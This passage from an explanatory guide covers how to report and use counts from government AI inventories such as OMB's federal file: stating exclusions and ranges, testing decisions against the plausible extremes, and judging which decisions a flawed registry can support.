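- **The stages included.** If the total covers planned or retired uses, give the number deployed as well.
- **The exclusions.** Name the organisations and kinds of use that the rules leave out.
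- **Changes in the rules.** Mention any that affect a comparison with an earlier year.
- **A range.** Show how far the figure could move if blank or doubtful entries went either way.

For the federal inventory, this might read: "OMB's file of 14 April 2026 has 3,611 entries. Of these, 1,040 are labelled deployed, and another 338 have no recognised stage and could be deployed. The file leaves out defence, intelligence, much research, and common commercial uses that agencies report separately. The 2024 file had 2,133 entries, but 407 of the 1,478 added since are from NASA, which began reporting more of its research." A headline is too short for all this, but it can use "agencies list 3,611 AI projects" instead of "agencies use AI in 3,611 ways".

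OMB's 2025 guidance includes a field for whether an agency should withhold an AI use from the public. OMB could use it to publish the number of uses withheld at each agency, without naming them. Readers would then at least know how many uses this exclusion removes from the public list.

### Which decisions can tolerate a poor registry

A simple test is to make the decision twice, once with the lowest plausible figure and once with the highest. If the choice is the same, the registry is good enough for that purpose. With the range of 333 to 427 above, a government that planned to hire another auditor once it had 300 tools in use could hire one. If its threshold were 400, it should check more entries first.

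| Decision | Main danger | Can a poor registry support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding systems to investigate | Entries that are wrong | Yes, because the investigation will check them |
| Continuing to collect an inventory | A count that is too low | Usually, because gaps are a reason to improve it |
| Planning chatbot training | Licences that nobody uses | Usually, if access is widespread |
| Estimating the cost of a law | Missing systems and unclear definitions | Only with a wide range |
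| Claiming that AI use has grown | Changes in what agencies report | No, without comparable data for both years |
| Deciding that no rules are needed | Missing systems | No |
| Choosing which systems need safeguards | Wrong risk labels | No |

For a report on generative AI, GAO used the inventories to select 12 agencies that had publicly reported such uses. It then checked what it found in OMB's combined files for 2023 and 2024. GAO could still have missed an agency that wrongly reported no uses, so the method works better for studying known users of AI than for finding unreported ones.

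Registries need to be most accurate when officials use them to choose which systems need safeguards. An accurate total doesn't help someone whose case is handled by a mislabelled tool. A sample can show that many labels are wrong, but officials then have to check every system that could seriously affect people, starting with deployed systems that lack the high-impact label.
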